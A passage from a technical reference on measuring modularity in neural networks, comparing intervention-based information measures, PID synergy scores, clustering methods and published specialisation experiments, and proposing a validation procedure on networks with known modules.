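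*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses an XOR circuit to show that the measure can also miss a strong connection. Suppose A is a fair bit and C is A XOR B. Setting B to 0 makes C equal to A, and setting B to 1 makes C the opposite of A. In both cases C is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(B → C) is 0, although changing B always changes C.

We can fix this by calculating the measure separately for each value of A and averaging the results. Once A is known, B determines C, so the average is 1 bit. We must still draw B independently of A. If B normally copies A and we insert only values of B that normally occur with the current value of A, B can't vary and the result is 0 again. Janzing and colleagues point out this flaw in a conditional version of Ay and Polani's measure.

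| Circuit | Does B affect C? | Mutual information of B and C | The same, given A | Intervention | Intervention, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A, C copies B | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C both copy A | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B independent, C is A XOR B | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B copies A, C is A XOR B | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last column is right for all four circuits. It is also the one to compare with a synergy score. During the intervention B is independent of A, and the PID equations with C as the target give

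```
intervention          = R + U_B
intervention, given A = U_B + S
```

The first version therefore leaves out synergy altogether. A researcher who used it to check a synergy score might conclude that two parts with high synergy were separate. (We derived this for this reference.)

Janzing and colleagues propose a different repair. They cut the connection from B to C, feed C an independent copy of B's signal, and measure how far the network's behaviour departs from normal. For a deterministic network with rounded activities, their measure is the average of −log₂ q over the inputs, where q is the share of inserted patterns that leave C unchanged for a given input. Shuffling B's recorded activities among the inputs provides these patterns. In the table's last circuit, C is normally always 0, and half of the inserted values keep it there, so q is 1/2 and the connection has a strength of 1 bit.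 Without rounding, almost every insertion would change C slightly, and the result would be a poor measure of the connection's strength.

Interventions also help when parts exchange signals over time. In the GET-GET example, which Janzing and colleagues credit to Ay and Polani, two nodes copy each other's bit at every step, so each node's next bit is the one it held two steps before. The transfer entropy is 1 bit given only the receiving node's present state, but zero given its whole past, which already determines its next bit. An intervention still detects the connection, because replacing one node's bit changes the other node's next bit.

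The main drawback of inserting activity from one input while the network processes another is that it can create combinations of activity that never occur in normal use. One part may respond to these combinations even if it never responds to the other part on real inputs. CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq were also unsure how to apply their measure to parts that cover several layers and send signals in both directions.

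### Turning the intervention into a partition score

CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq outline a way to score a whole network. They measure the information exchanged between the two parts of every possible division, and take the division with the least exchange as the modules. The score is

```
score = average exchange over all divisions / least exchange
```

If divisions exchange 6 bits on average and the best one exchanges 0.5 bits, the score is 12. The score is 1 when every division exchanges the same amount, which means the network has no natural modules. It is infinite when the network has two unconnected halves.

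A search for the division with the least information exchange can also single out a dead neuron, because it exchanges nothing with the rest of the network. CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq recognise that small parts naturally send little information and want to weight the divisions to allow for this, but they don't specify the weighting. A search that uses their original measure could also choose a bad division because XOR hides the exchange across it.

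Trying every division of a real network is impractical because each one needs its own run through the training inputs. One proposal is to estimate the average from a random sample and look for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best divisions found so far. A measure that needs less computation, such as one based on weights, could guide most of the search, with occasional interventions to check it.

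One can check a synergy score without the full search by ranking a proposed division and a few hundred random ones with the same part sizes, first by synergy and then by exchange, and comparing the two orders. The two measures won't always agree. For example, the two earlier networks with an XOR output have the same synergy about the output, but the parts exchange information in only one of them.

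### Specialisation in networks with two known modules

Béna and Goodman's experiments provide an independent measure to compare with synergy. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, they built recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module receives an image of a handwritten digit. The network has to return the first digit if both are odd or both are even, and the second otherwise. Each module therefore only has to recognise its own digit and send the other module one bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

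They varied the fraction p of possible connections that exist between the modules. For this design, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), so Q ranges from 0 with every connection to almost 0.5 with just one in each direction. They measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** train a new network to read each digit from one module's activity.
- **Ablation:** silence one module and measure how much harder it becomes to read each digit.
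- **Correlation:** keep one digit fixed, change the other, and measure how similar the module's activity stays.

Each method gives a specialisation score from 0, when neither module favours a digit, to 1, when each is linked only to its own digit. Specialisation was weak even in networks with Q above 0.4, and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. At a Q of 0.4, about 11% of the possible connections between the modules are present, or 69 out of 625 in each direction. In an earlier preprint, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman used modules of 100 neurons. Two of their three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the connections between modules present. The third, based on which weights are needed for each digit, increased substantially once Q reached about 0.4.

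Factors other than connections also affected specialisation. It fell when the two digits were often the same, and when both modules received both images. It was higher when the modules shared one readout than when each had its own, and higher still with a narrow bottleneck before the readout. It also changed while the network was running. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a synergy score could depend on which time step one records.

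Béna and Goodman did not calculate synergy, but we can work out the synergy score for two idealised cases. In the first, each module encodes its own digit and whether the other digit is odd or even. In the second, each module encodes both digits. We assume the two digits are independent and every digit value is equally likely.

| What each module knows | Specialisation by probing | Synergy about the answer | Synergy about the first digit | Unique information about the first digit |
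|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own digit and whether the other is odd | 0.89 | 1.16 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Both digits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The synergy about the answer is the same under BROJA and MMI. In the specialised network, each module encodes the full answer only half of the time. The rest of the time, it encodes only whether the answer is odd or even, so each module alone has 2.16 of the answer's 3.32 bits. In the second network, either module can give the answer by itself.

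A score based on low synergy would therefore rank these two networks in the wrong order if the target were the answer, and would not distinguish them if the target were one digit. Adding connections mainly turns unique information about each digit into redundant information. The first module's unique information about its digit tracks specialisation here, which supports using it as a separate criterion. A real network may lie between these cases or store the digits differently, so this prediction still needs testing.

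### Grouping units by their inputs or their effects

When a network has no built-in modules, a researcher has to find candidate divisions another way. *Clustering units in neural networks* compared several methods on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. The researchers trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of dropout and two weight penalties. They discarded 21 of these 270 networks for accuracy below 80%, and used 500 untrained networks for comparison.

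The input-side methods group units whose activities vary together, or which are sensitive to the same changes in the image. One output-side method groups units that affect the network's outputs in similar ways. The other uses the second derivative of the training loss L with respect to two units' activities:

```
∂²L / ∂h_i ∂h_j
```

This derivative measures how much the effect of changing one unit depends on the other. It is 0 if the loss is h₁ + h₂, where the units act separately, and 1 if the loss is h₁ × h₂. Of these methods, this one seems the closest to synergy, because it detects units whose effects depend on each other. But it sums the derivatives over all inputs before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative interactions can cancel.

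The input-side and output-side groupings agreed little, so a synergy score can't match both. A useful test is whether BROJA synergy is lower across the output-side division than across random divisions of the same sizes. A match with the input-side division would be less convincing, because units that vary together may be copies of each other.

Dropout produced clearer clusters and raised the modularity score, Q, more than either weight penalty did, but the researchers say that this has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module. Agreement between low synergy and this kind of Q would therefore be weak evidence that synergy measures modularity.

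### Training networks to have separate clusters

Instead of looking for modules after training, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, rewarded networks for forming them. They define clusterability as the share of squared weights that lie within clusters:

```
C = Σ w² within clusters / Σ w² in total
```

If a network has two weights, 3 and 1, and only the first is inside a cluster, then C = 9/10. If the weights have no cluster structure, k equal clusters give a C of about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the clustering algorithm found two clusters with a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for two random clusters.

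They then divided the units into four arbitrary clusters of equal size and added a term rewarding high clusterability to the training objective. To test specialisation, they ran the network with only one cluster switched on, then with only one switched off. On CIFAR-10, some clusters specialised in certain classes, including one that was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Clusters also specialised in networks trained without the added term. In the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, clusters did not specialise in particular topics with or without the term.

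Clustering produced smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues removed connections that did not contribute to recognising a given class and counted the parameters that remained. On average, the circuits in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had 61.25% more parameters than those in clustered networks. The connections between clusters made up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so removing them can't by itself explain the difference.

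These results seem to conflict with Béna and Goodman's finding that extreme separation produces specialisation. The inputs may explain the difference. Béna and Goodman gave each module its own digit in their main experiment, whereas here earlier layers can give every cluster information about the whole image. Specialisation in their networks was also weaker when both modules received both digits.

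For about 80% of the samples, the clustered version of GPT-2 could not make the correct prediction with only one of a layer's four clusters active, whichever cluster it was. This could mean that the clusters hold synergistic information. Because their weights are largely separate, that would count against defining modularity as low synergy. But switching off three clusters also gives later layers unfamiliar activity, which could cause errors without any synergy. A PID of the intact network's activity could help tell these explanations apart.

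### Validation on networks with known modules

A direct test would vary cross-connections, input correlation, duplication and the readout one at a time. A measure of separation should change with the cross-connections and stay constant when the others vary. The table shows the expected results for a simple circuit constructed for this reference. Part A starts with a bit x and part B with a bit z. In the baseline, each part keeps its bit and the output copies A.

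| Change from the baseline | Should the score change? | Mutual information of the parts | Synergy about the output | Synergy about A's next state | Intervention from B to A, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copies B's bit | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A takes the XOR of both bits | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The input bits agree 90% of the time | No | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
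| Both parts receive x | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The output is the XOR of both parts | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth columns use the parts' states just before the output. Synergy about the output changes only with the readout and misses both connections. When A itself computes the XOR, A alone determines the output, so there is no synergy. Synergy about A's next state detects the XOR connection but misses the copied bit, which is unique information from B. Only the intervention detects both connections and is unaffected by the readout.

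Trained networks are a harder test because they can store information in less tidy ways. Only the first of these changes requires retraining the modules:

- **Cross-connections:** Train several networks at each level, from no connections between the modules to all possible ones. Measure the exchange with the intervention as well, because a network may ignore some connections or send a lot through a few.
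- **Input correlation:** Run unconnected modules on inputs with independent features, then on inputs with correlated features.
- **Duplication:** Add an exact copy of one module to the other part and give the copy the same input as the original, without connecting the two parts.
- **Readout:** Freeze the modules and train new final units, such as one that reports both results separately, one that adds them and one that computes their parity.

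For each network, the researcher would calculate the BROJA synergy across the known division and across random divisions with parts of the same sizes, alongside shuffled and untrained controls. The researcher could also hide the known division and check whether a search for low-synergy divisions finds it.

The result supports low synergy as a measure of modularity if synergy rises with the measured exchange and stays about the same under the other three changes. It counts against the measure if synergy stays flat or falls as the exchange increases, or if a new readout changes the score while the modules are frozen. The result is mixed if the known division has less synergy than nearly all the random ones but synergy doesn't track the exchange. In that case, the score may help locate modules without measuring how separate they are. The test is inconclusive if the estimator can't detect synergy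 that the researcher has added to the data.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* already covers part of this procedure. It varied the cross-connections, the correlation between the digits, whether the modules shared inputs and how the readout worked, but measured specialisation instead of synergy. The code is public, so a researcher could train the same networks and compute their PID scores.

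The version in Béna and Goodman's preprint with a five-neuron bottleneck in each module would be the easiest to test first. With two activity levels per neuron, each part has 32 states, few enough for an exact BROJA solver. The inputs are pairs of images, so the 60,000 MNIST training images provide billions of combinations. With a million random pairs and a ten-digit target, the earlier bias formula predicts less than 0.01 bits of false joint information.
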